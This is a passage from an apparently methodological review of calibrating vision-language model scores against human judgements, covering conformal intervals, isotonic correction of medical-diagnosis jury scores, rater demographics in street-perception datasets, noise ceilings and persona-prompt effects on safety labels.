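|---|---|---|---|---|---|
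| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 32.2% | 75.1% | 1.03 | 0.40 | 3.05 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 34.2% | 76.1% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 70.3% | 1.12 | 0.46 | 2.85 |
| No judge: always "4" | 31.3% | 76.4% | 1.03 | none | 3.11 |

The judges' ratings were hardly better than a constant as absolute scores. Gemini was the best of the three at ranking but had the largest average error, because it overused 1 and 5. Only Gemini's intervals were clearly narrower than intervals computed without the judge's ratings. When Kumar and colleagues rounded LLaVA-Critic's intervals to whole scores, 69% of them covered the entire scale. Using the midpoint of the unrounded interval as a corrected score lowered the average error only from 1.02 to 0.99.

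The widths depended strongly on the task, as this selection from the 14 datasets shows.

| Questions about | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image aesthetics (AesBench) | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Text in images (TextVQA) | 2.81 | 3.10 | 2.33 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.83 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
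| AI-generated images (DiffusionDB) | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.38 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 3.58 | 2.93 |

Even the narrow intervals for aesthetics cover about half of the 1-to-5 scale, which spans four points. The abstract's figure of about 40% appears to come from dividing by five instead of four. Difficulty also varied among the subjective questions, and the intervals for AI-generated images, which belong to the same "aesthetics" category, were among the widest.

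### Why good ranking can leave absolute scores useless

LLaVA-Critic ranked answers about charts better than those in any other dataset, with a correlation of 0.51, but its intervals for them were 3.08 points wide. For answers about Wikipedia images, its correlation was only 0.16, yet its intervals were narrower, at 2.38 points. Kumar and colleagues explain that ranking requires only the right order, while scoring also requires the right distances between scores. That is true of raw scores, but their conformal method learns a map from the judge's output to human scores, so poor spacing between the judge's scores can't be the main cause.

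The leftover scatter is a better explanation. At a correlation of r, even the least-squares line leaves errors with a standard deviation of s_y·√(1 − r²), where s_y is the standard deviation of the human scores (1.27 on this benchmark). If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval is 3.29 times as wide as this standard deviation.

| Correlation with human scores | Approximate width of a 90% interval |
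|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 points |
| 0.8 | 2.5 points |
| 0.9 | 1.8 points |

A correlation of 0.8 would be good for ranking, but the interval would still cover more than half of the scale. The width also depends on s_y, so if people give nearly all answers similar scores, the intervals are narrow even when the judge can't rank the answers. This may have happened with the Wikipedia images.

LLaVA-Critic's intervals were much narrower, at 0.68 points wide, on Polaris, a set of image captions with scores averaged over several people. Kumar and colleagues credit the clearer task and cleaner labels, but Polaris also has many easy cases. LLaVA-Critic matched the human score exactly on 99.6% of the captions that people scored 1, and on at most 64.2% of those at any other score. Given its overall accuracy of 80.9%, at least 47% of the captions must have had a human score of 1. Phi-4's intervals were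 3.60 points wide on a sample of 924 of these captions, so clean labels don't guarantee narrow intervals.

The guarantee holds only on average, and coverage differs greatly between good and bad items. On the main benchmark, LLaVA-Critic's unrounded intervals contained the human score for 99.7% of the answers that people scored 3, but for only 53% of those scored 1. The judge rated bad answers far too highly, so its intervals were often too high to include the human score. This makes the intervals least reliable for someone trying to find the worst items.

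Using separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard datasets shrank the rounded intervals on the easy ones from 3.55 to 2.96 points and raised coverage on the hard ones from 96.7% to 98.2%. Pooling all three judges' probabilities gave intervals of 3.14 points, wider than Gemini's alone.

### Correcting a jury's scores to those of expert panels

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, applied isotonic regression to scores for medical diagnoses. Ten multimodal models diagnosed patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg from scans, laboratory results and clinical notes. In separate runs, a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the results from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and the risk to the patient.

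The jury received only the output it was scoring and a reference answer from specialists, without any images or the patient's records. The experiment is therefore evidence about correcting judgements of text, although the text described patients whose scans the diagnosing models had received.

Panels of two specialists had scored 330 of the diagnoses. The jury was about one point stricter than the panels on average. The team fitted a separate isotonic regression for each jury model and each of the four qualities, twelve in all. The corrected scores had no average offset, but a least-squares fit always removes the average offset on its own calibration data.

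The correction also roughly halved the differences between the diagnosing models. On a composite score that leaves out reasoning, the gap between the best and worst of the ten models fell from 0.48 to 0.25 points. With the hospital's original ward diagnoses included, the variation from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%. The order of the models barely changed. On the composite that includes reasoning, GPT-5 Mini and o3 moved from just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.01 points ahead of it. The order can change because the composite averages several separately corrected scores.

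Bassett and colleagues attribute the compression to the scale's upper limit of 5, because the correction raised all the scores but could not raise any past that limit. But the corrected averages were only about 4. Isotonic regression also tends to narrow the range when agreement is weak, even without a ceiling, and the jury's rank correlations with the panels were only 0.52 to 0.68.

This compression can be right for a single case but wrong for a comparison of models. Suppose a jury's scores equal the panel's scores plus random noise, and the noise has the same variance as the panel's scores. The best correction then halves every difference, because half of the variance in the raw scores is noise. But averaging over 300 cases removes nearly all the noise, so the raw gap between two models is close to the true gap, and the correction wrongly halves it. If the specialists instead use a narrower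 range than the jury, the corrected gap is the right one. The published averages don't show which explanation is correct.

The number of dangerous results changed even more. Before the correction, 29 of GPT-5.1's 288 cases had a composite score below 2, as did 65 of the 300 ward diagnoses. Afterwards, with the threshold raised to 2.5, the numbers were 1 and 5. Bassett and colleagues acknowledge that the new threshold is stricter and compare it to a raw score of about 1.5. It is probably even stricter, because a straight line through the published averages turns a raw 2 into roughly 3.3, so many cases that were below the old threshold would now be well above the new one. The drop is therefore weak evidence about safety. After a correction that compresses the scores, an analyst has to reset any threshold using cases that experts have labelled as dangerous.

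### Using more than the written score

Before a VLM answers "6", it assigns a probability to every possible score. Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, use these probabilities to rate the beauty of photographs and artworks. They calculate an expected score by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the model gives one photograph a 50% chance of a 6, 30% of a 7 and 20% of an 8, and another a 50% chance of a 6, 30% of a 5 and 20% of a 4. The written score is 6 for both, but the expected scores are 6.7 and 5.3.

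They tested six open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 3,000 photographs that about 25 people each had rated. The average of the models' written scores had a rank correlation of 0.822 with the average human rating, and the average of their expected scores reached 0.835. The expected score also did better than the written one for each model individually. Using the expected score requires no human ratings, and it improves the ranking because the probabilities separate images that the written score leaves tied.

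Jadhav and colleagues then corrected the models to one person's taste. Their inputs included the models' hidden states, which are the internal numbers from which a model produces its answer, and encodings from CLIP and two similar image models. Ten ratings are far too few to fit weights for several hundred inputs. The method therefore starts from weights fitted to many other people and adjusts them:

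w = (Σ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹(Σ⁻¹μ + Xᵀy/σ²).

X holds the inputs for the images that the new person has rated, y holds the ratings, and σ² is the noise variance of those ratings. μ is the average of the other raters' weights, and Σ describes how those raters differ from one another. The formula pulls the new person's weights towards those of the average rater, rather than towards zero as ridge regression does, and it pulls more weakly in the directions in which people's tastes are known to vary.

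The table gives the average rank correlation with one person's ratings of new images.

| Method | Photographs, 10 ratings | Photographs, 100 ratings | Artworks, 10 ratings | Artworks, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected scores, no correction | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Fit to the person's ratings alone | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Average weights of other raters | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
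| Other raters' weights, adjusted to the person | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Fitting a correction from scratch to ten of a person's ratings nearly halved the agreement on photographs, much as UrbanAlign's local fits sometimes made its verdicts worse. Using other people's ratings prevented this. The person's own ratings mattered more for artworks, where tastes differ more.

In a variant with more prompts and 100 ratings per person, a correction that used only the expected scores reached 0.625, and adding the models' hidden states raised this to 0.666. The hidden states therefore contain information about what people like that the scores do not. Commercial models rarely give access to hidden states, so this gain is mostly available for open models. Some models may have seen the photographs in training. Networks trained directly on this collection still did better under its original test procedure,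 with up to 0.74 against 0.68.

*Undertone* measures aesthetic taste, but the same gap appears in ratings of technical quality. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) compared the answers of five VLMs with those of a probe, a simple predictor that reads the model's last internal layer. Relative to human opinion, the answers were too high for colourful images and too low for sharp ones. On one collection of photographs, human ratings correlated at 0.60 with sharpness and almost not at all with colourfulness. An edit calculated directly from a formula brought the answers' correlations with such image properties to within 0.07 of the probe's. The models already contained the information needed for a better rating, but their answers did not fully use it.

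### Where the gains came from

Only the inpatient correction relied on rescaling alone. It removed an offset and barely changed the order of the models. *ELIQ* (2026), a method for predicting image quality without human labels, has an even simpler optional step that linearly rescales its predictions to the human range. This step does not affect its rank-based results.

Rankings improved because the methods used information that a single written score lacks. Averaging over prompts and reading the probabilities behind a score provided some of this information without any human ratings. Hidden states and the tastes of other raters provided more, but using them required access to the model's internals and a large collection of ratings. Borrowing street scores from similar anchors may also have added information, if the advantage of those scores over GPT-4o's own is real.

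The learned prompt weights and the conformal intervals mainly expressed uncertainty, which is useful if an analyst can use it to decide which images to send to people. The prompt ensemble's confidence could be used this way, since its errors became less frequent as its confidence rose. Most of the rounded intervals on the general benchmark ran from 1 to 5, so an analyst could not use them to decide which items to check first.

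## Whose judgements the human ratings record

A calibrated score estimates how a particular group of people would answer a specific question about a given set of images. If that group differs from the people a city needs to hear from, better calibration only brings the scores closer to the wrong people's judgements. Most research on street scenes uses ratings from the volunteers of Place Pulse 2.0, and researchers know little about them.

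Beneduce and colleagues say these volunteers came mostly from the Global North. The published shares for the five countries with the most users can't confirm or rule this out, because almost a third of users came from elsewhere. The shares also count users rather than votes, and the national mix of votes may differ because some users voted far more than others. According to Dubey and colleagues, 6,118 users voted once, 30 voted more than 1,000 times each, and one voted 7,168 times.

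### Asking residents of five cities

In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a survey that recorded who was voting. A market research firm recruited 200 adults in each of five places: Santiago, greater Amsterdam, Nigeria, Singapore, and San Francisco with Santa Clara. The resulting dataset, SPECS, has 400 daytime street images, 80 each from Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco.

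Participants gave their gender, age, income, education and ethnicity, and took a ten-question personality test. Each then compared 50 pairs of images, five on each of ten axes, without being told where the streets were. Six axes came from Place Pulse. For the other four, participants chose which place looked greener, which looked better for walking, which looked better for cycling, and which they would rather live near.

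The team turned the votes into Q scores, the same adjusted win rates from 0 to 10 that Moreno-Vera and Poco used. It computed separate scores for each group of raters and tested whether the groups' averages differed. The table lists the 15 differences that were significant at the 5% level. The personality rows compare raters in the top quarter for each trait with those in the bottom quarter.

| Trait | Raters from | Axes with a difference |
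|---|---|---|
| Gender | All five places together | Safe |
| Gender | United States; Nigeria | Live nearby; cycle |
| Age | Netherlands | Cycle |
| Income (lowest against middle and highest) | United States | Safe (two differences) |
| Education | United States | Safe |
| Ethnicity | United States | Lively |
| Extraversion | Nigeria and the United States | Lively, beautiful |
| Conscientiousness | United States; all five places together | Safe; walk |
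| Agreeableness | Singapore | Green |
| Neuroticism | Singapore | Wealthy |
| Openness | Nigeria | Boring |

Quintana and colleagues conclude that demographics and personality shape how people see streets. The tests are weaker evidence for this than the list suggests. Ten traits, ten axes and six sets of raters (each place, and all of them together) allow up to 600 tests, of which about 30 would be significant by chance alone. Some tests were excluded because a group had too few votes, but 15 significant results are still unsurprising.

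The tests also compare groups' average Q scores, which hardly depend on taste. Choosing one image gives it a win and the other a loss, so a group's average is always close to 5, or a little lower if its members often answered "both are the same". If women and men ranked all the streets in opposite orders, their averages would still be almost equal. Comparing two groups' scores street by street would show whether they disagree, but SPECS has few votes for this. Each place supplied about five comparisons per image on each axis, and the age comparison needed as few as ten images.

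Comparisons between cities avoid this problem, because one group's average for a city can be well above or below 5. Participants from Santiago rated the other four cities 0.48 standard deviations more beautiful than their own. Participants in Nigeria rated Abuja about 0.2 standard deviations safer and livelier than the other cities, but 0.39 less beautiful. Part of each gap arises because the cities look different. The Amsterdam ratings more clearly suggest a local point of view. Amsterdam had the highest median for safety when everyone's votes were combined, yet people from the Amsterdam area rated the other cities 0.05 standard deviations safer.

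### Are models trained on Place Pulse too positive?

Quintana and colleagues also scored the 400 images with an image model that other researchers had trained on Place Pulse votes. Its median score was higher than the participants' on every positive axis, by 15% for "safe", 24% for "wealthy", 38% for "beautiful" and 71% for "lively". It was up to 32% lower on the negative axes, though the 1% gap for "depressing" was not significant. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the model's scores are too favourable and recommend retraining such models on local ratings.

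However, the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. The model was trained to separate the top 5% of Place Pulse images from the bottom 5%, and its score is ten times the probability that an image belongs with the top group. The median of that score need not be near 5, whereas Q scores are constructed to centre near 5. Quintana and colleagues note that Q scores are valid only within the pool of votes that produced them.

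The images also differ. Place Pulse sampled locations from a uniform grid over each whole city, while SPECS used images of city centres in clear weather and left out highways and deserted roads. If city centres are livelier than the average Place Pulse street, an accurate model should score them higher, which would fit "lively" having the largest gap. Comparing medians therefore can't separate a difference between raters from a difference between images, or show whether the model ranks the streets as the participants did.

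The same issue affects any correction fitted to scores from pairwise votes. If Quintana and colleagues had surveyed Amsterdam and Abuja separately, the average street in each city would have scored about 5. A model calibrated to each city's survey would then rate the two cities as looking equally safe, even if people who saw both would have judged one to look safer.

### What a photograph leaves out

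In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding Human Perception of Place with Geospatial Data Science*, which predates the use of VLMs for this task, Kang (2023) compared image-based scores for Stockholm with residents' survey answers. An image model trained on Stockholm residents' choices between street photographs scored about a million Street View images, and Kang averaged the scores over 419 small areas. The survey answers came from the city's 2020 safety survey, in which 20,781 residents said how safe they felt in their own neighbourhood, whether they felt safe outside alone late at night, and how often they had worried about crime in the past year.

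The two measures correlated at 0.286, so either one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Compared with the residents' answers, the image scores were higher in areas with more bars, shops, forest and older people, and lower in areas with more petrol stations.

The image model had learned from local people's votes, so foreign raters can't explain the gap. The two groups answered different questions: the raters judged how a street looked in a photograph, while the residents reported on living there, including at night. Calibrating to votes on photographs can't remove the gap, because those votes leave out what the residents know. To predict residents' fear of crime, a planner would have to fit the correction to survey answers, and the images might not contain enough information to predict those answers.

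Kang also used the Stockholm votes to test a model trained on Place Pulse. Its mean squared error was 1.86, compared with 0.82 for the local model. This suggests local ratings help, but a straight-line correction fitted to some Stockholm votes might have removed some of the Place Pulse model's extra error without retraining.

Within Stockholm, Kang found little sign that demographics mattered. Scores from men's votes alone correlated with the overall scores at 0.79, and scores from women's votes at 0.86. But each group's votes are also part of the overall score, which raises both figures. If the overall score were a weighted average of the two groups' scores, the men's and women's scores would correlate with each other at only about

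0.79 × 0.86 − √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.86²)) ≈ 0.37.

That low figure makes the high correlations poor evidence that men and women agree. It doesn't prove that they disagree, because noise from small numbers of votes could account for much of it.

### Where raters disagree

Mushkani's Montreal benchmark measured disagreement directly. Twelve participants from seven community organisations answered questions about 100 images, half of them photographs and half realistic synthetic scenes. They filled in 230 forms in French, each with 30 questions on matters such as seating, vegetation, maintenance and overall impression. For questions that allowed only one answer, Mushkani used the majority's choice as the reference and left out ties.

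Mushkani measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but works for any number of raters. Agreement was highest on how many people were present, seating and economic activity. It was lowest or unstable on inclusive design features, the time shown and the size of the space. Because size is a physical quantity, low agreement doesn't always reflect differences in taste.

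The seven VLMs' average scores over all the questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for a Claude Sonnet model. The models tended to score higher on questions where the raters agreed more, but there were exceptions. Raters agreed fairly well about economic activity, but the models' scores were middling. Raters agreed little about size, yet the models' scores there were among their highest, possibly because alpha can be low when most answers fall into a single category, while a model that favours this category scores well.

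Mushkani infers that models struggle where people do, but some of the trend would appear even if the models were equally good at every question. With 230 forms for 100 images, the "majority" answer often came from only one or two people. Suppose a model always gives the answer that most people in Montreal would give, and Mushkani checks it against one rater per image. The model would score 95% on a question where 95% of people share the usual answer, but 65% on one where 65% do.

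For the question closest to a perceptual axis, raters had to give their overall impression by picking one of "inviting", "accessible", "comfortable", "inclusive", "safe and secure", "diverse", "cannot judge" and "not applicable". Two people who both found a square comfortable and safe could disagree just by picking different words. The list also had no negative option, so someone who found a street threatening could express this only by declining to answer.

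Several models chose "not applicable" more often than people did. The prompt told the models to choose it whenever the evidence was unclear, while people could choose "cannot judge" in those cases. Mushkani first interpreted the pattern as a difference in the models' assumptions about subjective categories, but the later paper on the same data acknowledges that it is consistent with the prompt's instruction.

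### Keeping disagreement when a decision needs one number

That later paper, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that benchmarks should publish the spread of answers and the rate of "cannot judge" responses alongside any consensus label. A majority label makes a 51–49 split look the same as a 95–5 split. If a model's answer differs from the label, a reader can't tell whether the model missed something visible or gave the other answer to an open question.

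A "cannot judge" answer may mean that the photograph doesn't show enough or that the rater rejects the question. Counting these answers as ordinary labels can inflate agreement, because a model and a person who both decline count as a match. Leaving them out without reporting it hides how often the model declines. Street-perception studies that drop tied votes have a similar problem, because their accuracy figures leave out the pairs that people could not separate.

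Mushkani also wants the people affected by a decision to have a say in the categories and scoring rules, and each revision to be published as a new version of the benchmark. Such a process could catch flaws like the missing negative option in Montreal. Mushkani acknowledges that reporting reliability and abstentions would have little value if it never changed which model looks best, how risky its use appears or how a benchmark is revised.

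The best reply is that a city that can afford to relight only one street has to rank its streets, and for that it needs one number per street, not a distribution of opinions. Mushkani answers a related objection, that majority labels are enough, by arguing that a low score against an unstable label can look like a failure of the model. This is a good reason for caution in testing models, but it doesn't help the city choose a street.

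The city needs one number per street only at the end of the process, and there are several ways to calculate it. Suppose people who walk after dark rate street A 3 for safety and everyone else rates it 7, while both groups rate street B 4.5. If the city weights the two groups equally, A averages 5 and B averages 4.5, so it relights B. If it goes by the group that feels least safe, it relights A. But if the dataset contains only the averages, someone has already chosen the first rule, and the city can't apply the second.

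### How few votes each rating rests on

Measuring disagreement requires several votes on the same pair of images, and few pairs in Place Pulse have them. Its 110,988 images form about six billion possible pairs, so the game rarely showed the same pair twice. The later version of *UrbanAlign* required at least two votes per pair and used between 449 and 1,412 pairs per axis, although every axis has more than 111,000 comparisons. Nearly all the other pairs have only one person's vote.

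Each image receives more votes than each pair because it appears in several pairs. Dubey and colleagues report an average of 7.67 comparisons per image for "safe" but only 2.40 for "boring".

Gu, Quintana and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Image-based Surveys for Urban Visual Perception*, measured how many votes an image needs for a stable score. They recruited 309 university students to rate 30 scenes from Lima, Amsterdam and Athens, each in three image formats, and collected about 92 comparisons per image on each axis. They then repeatedly drew two separate sets of votes, computed scores from each, and checked how well the scores matched. They counted scores as stable when the squared correlation between the two sets reached 0.8, a correlation of about 0.89.

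| Type of score | Votes per image, fastest axis | Votes per image, slowest axis |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on a five-point scale | 12 | 19 |
| Q score from comparisons | 22 | 29 |
| TrueSkill rating from comparisons | 29 | 37 |

Later studies often use 22 votes per image as the minimum, but that number applies only to Q scores on the axis that settled fastest. TrueSkill needed at least 29. Beneduce and colleagues used TrueSkill on images with 22 or more votes, so some of their ratings are based on too few votes by this standard. Gu and colleagues found similar minimums for the SPECS votes, 20 to 36 for Q scores and 27 to 34 for TrueSkill, although they had to extrapolate beyond 15 votes.

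A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, gives a rough idea of what this means for Place Pulse. If scores based on one vote each would correlate at r, scores based on v votes correlate at

v·r / (1 + (v − 1)·r).

A correlation of 0.89 at 29 votes implies an r of about 0.23. Two independent sets of "safe" ratings would then correlate at about 0.69 with 7.67 votes per image, and two sets of "boring" ratings at about 0.41 with 2.40. The formula assumes that every vote is equally informative, and Place Pulse volunteers were more varied than these students, so the true figures could be lower.

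Gu and colleagues also invited the students back ten days later to answer the same questions, and 281 did. For comparisons, the median weighted kappa between a student's two sets of answers was 0.64 or 0.71, depending on how heavily the weighting penalised larger disagreements. The average between different students was 0.59, so students agreed with themselves only slightly more than with one another. Much of the disagreement in this fairly uniform group came from students changing their answers rather than from lasting differences in taste.

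Researchers can reduce this noise by removing unreliable raters, but how they identify those raters affects whose views remain. Gu and colleagues removed the quarter of students who agreed least with the others. The remaining students were more consistent with their own earlier answers, which suggests that the filter mostly removed careless responses. In a more diverse population, the same filter would also remove careful people who hold a minority view.

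### How well a perfect model could score

Noise in the human answers limits how well any model can score against them, a limit called the noise ceiling. A model can exceed the rate at which two raters agree, although people often take that rate to be the ceiling.

Suppose that for every pair of streets there is an answer most people would give, and each rater gives it 80% of the time. Two raters agree when both give the usual answer or both depart from it, which happens in

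0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, or 68% of cases.

A model that always gives the usual answer matches a single rater 80% of the time. A second rater would match less often, because both sets of answers would then be noisy. Agreement also depends on the reference used, as these figures for the same raters show.

| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One rater with another rater | 68% |
| One rater with the majority of three other raters | 74% |
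| Perfect model with one rater | 80% |
| One rater with the majority of three raters, including that rater | 84% |
| Perfect model with the majority of three raters | 90% |

A study can thus report "human agreement" of 68%, 74% or 84% for the same people. The 84% is inflated because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. A model that beats the human figure may still be well below the highest score it could reach, which is 90% if the reference is the majority of three votes. This also helps explain how some models in *UrbanFeel* could outscore the second group of students without agreeing closely with the annotators.

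The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If raters were instead unanimous on 36% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two raters would still agree on 68% of pairs, but no model could match a single rater on more than 68%. The ceiling against one rater can be as low as the agreement between two raters, but no lower. For 68% agreement, the ceiling is therefore between 68% and 80%, and researchers need several votes on each pair to locate it within that range.

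*UrbanAlign* reports 81.6% accuracy on "safe" and claims that this matches human agreement. Even if that figure were reliable, the method could still be well below the highest possible accuracy. Suppose two people agree on 82% of pairs, and all pairs are equally hard. Each person then gives the usual answer 90% of the time, and a perfect model would match the majority of three votes on 97% of pairs. A method with 82% accuracy would match the agreement between two people but be 15 points below the perfect model. The test was also too small to show how close the method came.

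A model's correlation with human ratings also has a ceiling. If two independent sets of human ratings correlate at R, even a model that perfectly predicts the average opinion can be expected to correlate with one set at only √R. With the rough estimates for Place Pulse, this gives about 0.83 for "safe" and 0.64 for "boring". A model with a correlation of 0.6 on both axes could therefore improve a lot on "safe", but almost no improvement on "boring" would be measurable from the votes.

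### When the average fits no group

More votes reduce noise, but they don't remove differences in how groups judge streets. Suppose two equally large groups rate the safety of three streets, and a model's raw scores happen to be close to the first group's.

| Street | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled average | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lane | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Shopping street | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
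| Station square | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

A correction with several inputs could fit the pooled averages exactly. The average error against the pooled ratings would then fall from 1.67 points to zero, and a study would report perfect calibration. But the average error would rise from 0.33 points to 2 against group 1's ratings, and fall from 3.67 to 2 against group 2's. The calibrated scores would also rank the shopping street as the safest, which neither group does.

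If group 1 casts a share p of the votes and the two groups' ratings of a street differ by d points, the pooled average is off by (1 − p)·d for group 1 and p·d for group 2. With a gap of 6 points and equal shares, it is off by 3 points for both groups. With the same gap and 80% of the votes from group 1, it is off by 1.2 points for group 1 and 4.8 for group 2. The pooled average is therefore closer to the ratings of the group that votes more, and in an open online game nobody controls which group that is.

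The gaps in SPECS are much smaller than in this example. The largest gap between a group's own city and the others is 0.48 standard deviations. If two equal groups differed by that much, their pooled average would be only 0.24 standard deviations from each group's average. Place Pulse has few votes per image, so noise would usually hide such a gap on any one street. But averaging over the thousands of streets in a city map largely cancels the noise and leaves any consistent gap between groups.

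An analyst can fit a separate correction for each group, or include the group as an input, if the dataset records who cast each vote. Place Pulse doesn't record this, and SPECS has few votes per group. More votes per group may not be enough. Quintana, Liang and Biljecki (2026), in *Wildly Efficient*, trained models to predict the ratings of particular demographic groups and found that accuracy rose steadily with more data on some axes but fluctuated on others. Where it fluctuated, they suggest giving raters clearer guidance on what the question means or choosing the images more deliberately.

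## Whether agreement rests on the cues people use

Even with representative human ratings, a correction can depend on a coincidence. Suppose people in one city judge a street's safety only by how well kept it is, and a model judges it only by how much greenery it sees. Leafy streets there are usually well kept, so the model's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.8. This is surface alignment, where a model agrees with people on a benchmark without relying on the cues they use. The agreement may fail on other images.

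Calibration strengthens the agreement. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the least-squares line has a mean squared error of 1.44, compared with 4 for predicting the mean human rating for every street. The line would do equally well on held-out streets from the same city. The table shows the results of using the same line in other cities, where the averages and spreads are the same but greenery and upkeep are related differently.

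| City | Correlation of greenery with upkeep | Error of calibrated scores | Error of the human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration city | 0.8 | 1.44 | 4 |
| Greenery unrelated to upkeep | 0 | 6.56 | 4 |
| Greenest streets often neglected | −0.3 | 8.48 | 4 |

When the correlation drops below 0.4, the calibrated scores are worse than a constant prediction. The raw scores fail in the same cities because both sets of scores rank streets by greenery.

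### The reasons models give

The simplest way to look for a model's cues is to ask the model for them. Beneduce and colleagues asked their four models for three keywords with each Safe or Unsafe label, without suggesting what to look for. GPT-5.1's keywords for Safe streets formed essentially one cluster, including "residential", "well-maintained", "greenery" and "daylight". Its keywords for Unsafe streets formed three clusters: physical decay, a lack of people and lighting, and isolation with poor visibility. The other models used similar words. Many of these cues also appear in theories of urban safety, such as Jane Jacobs's argument that people watching a street help keep it safe.

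Beneduce and colleagues caution that the keywords are the models' justifications and may not reflect what caused the labels. The keyword "daylight", for example, fits nearly every image because Street View cars take their photographs by day, so it cannot explain why a model labels one street Safe and not another. The Safe keywords also include "greenery" and the Unsafe ones include "overgrown", so the lists don't show how a model would label a leafy street that nobody maintains.

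### How the labels change with a stated identity

The team then gave the model an identity, such as a female or an elderly observer, in the opening sentence of the prompt and kept the images and the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows the share of images the model labelled Unsafe, averaged over cities. The share was 51% in the human ratings.

| Identity in the prompt | LLaVA 1.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5.1 |
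|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 24.9% | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| Male | 8.9% | 26.7% | 23.7% | 24.5% |
| Female | 12.6% | 43.3% | 31.2% | 46.5% |
| Young | 21.6% | 43.1% | 26.6% | 29.5% |
| Middle-aged | 10.6% | 31.5% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| Elderly | 8.9% | 43.0% | 33.7% | 41.3% |
| White | 7.2% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| Native American | 43.9% | 42.6% | 40.3% | 25.1% |
| Black | 27.6% | 23.4% | 44.0% | 29.2% |

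When the prompt stated no identity, the models' labels matched the labels they gave when prompted as a male observer on 94% to 97% of images, and as a female observer on 74% to 94%. Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the default prompt is not demographically neutral. However, they have no ratings of these images from the groups named in the prompts, so the shifts in labels might reflect either how those groups see streets or stereotypes from the training data.

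Most of the changed labels went from Safe to Unsafe, as if the identity had moved the cut-off between the two. If the models gave scores instead of labels, a correction fitted to average human ratings could largely cancel that shift.

The correction would not change the order of the streets or the cues that produced it. When the male and female prompts led to different labels, the keywords for the female observer more often included isolation, poor lighting and the absence of pedestrians. If women do give these cues more weight than the model does under the default prompt, a tidy but deserted lane would still rank too high for them after calibration. City rankings changed little for Gemini and Qwen, but GPT-5.1's rankings under the default and female prompts correlated at only 0.77.

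All four models also had lower F1 scores in the Global South than in the Global North (50.6% against 73.3% for GPT-5.1). This is weak evidence that they rate southern streets less accurately, because F1 falls wherever fewer streets are safe, even for a model that always answers "Safe". LLaVA, which came closest to always answering "Safe", had the largest gap.

### General rules without the exceptions

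Surface alignment could arise because a model has learned a general rule, such as "greener streets look safer", without its exceptions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity*, found this kind of simplification when GPT-4o invented data about cities. Yecheng Zhang led both this study and UrbanAlign. In the invented cities, the share of built-up land typically fell with every kilometre from the centre, whereas in a typical real city it rose again 19 times on the way out. In invented neighbourhoods, shorter blocks went with more pedestrians, as Jacobs argued they should, but across 52 sites in Melbourne they went with fewer.

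These results come from text and numbers, so they don't show that GPT-4o simplifies photographs in the same way. The study's test on photographs measured only agreement. With ties allowed, GPT-4o gave the same answer as one randomly chosen Place Pulse voter in 55.0% of 6,000 comparisons (kappa 0.21). Agreement was higher for "beautiful", "wealthy" and "safe" than for the other three axes. Noise in the single votes limits how high this agreement could be.

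### Writing the cues down first

When a model captions an image before it is rated, people can check the caption against the photograph. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a VLM describe each street image, and a separate classifier then predicted low, neutral or high perceived risk from the text alone. They trained the classifier on 49 images that people had rated for fear of crime, and applied it to 654,115 Street View images of Manchester and Huddersfield in northern England.

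A readable caption doesn't show which words determined the rating. In one high-risk example, the caption mentioned graffiti, but 88% of its content belonged to a topic marked by words such as "empty" and "walking". Parkinson and colleagues conclude that emptiness drove the prediction, but the 88% measures the topic's share of the caption, not how much the classifier relied on that topic.

The team then collected 3,669 ratings of how safe people would feel at the places shown in 494 of the Huddersfield images. The predictions correlated with the average ratings at only 0.262. Disagreement among the raters explains only part of this low correlation. Two people rating the same image differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale. When the team split each image's raters into random halves, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.356, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to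 a reliability of 0.525 for the full set. A perfect prediction could therefore reach a correlation of about √0.525 = 0.72, and the classifier reached just over a third of that. (Parkinson and colleagues give the maximum as 0.737, slightly more than their reliability figure implies.)

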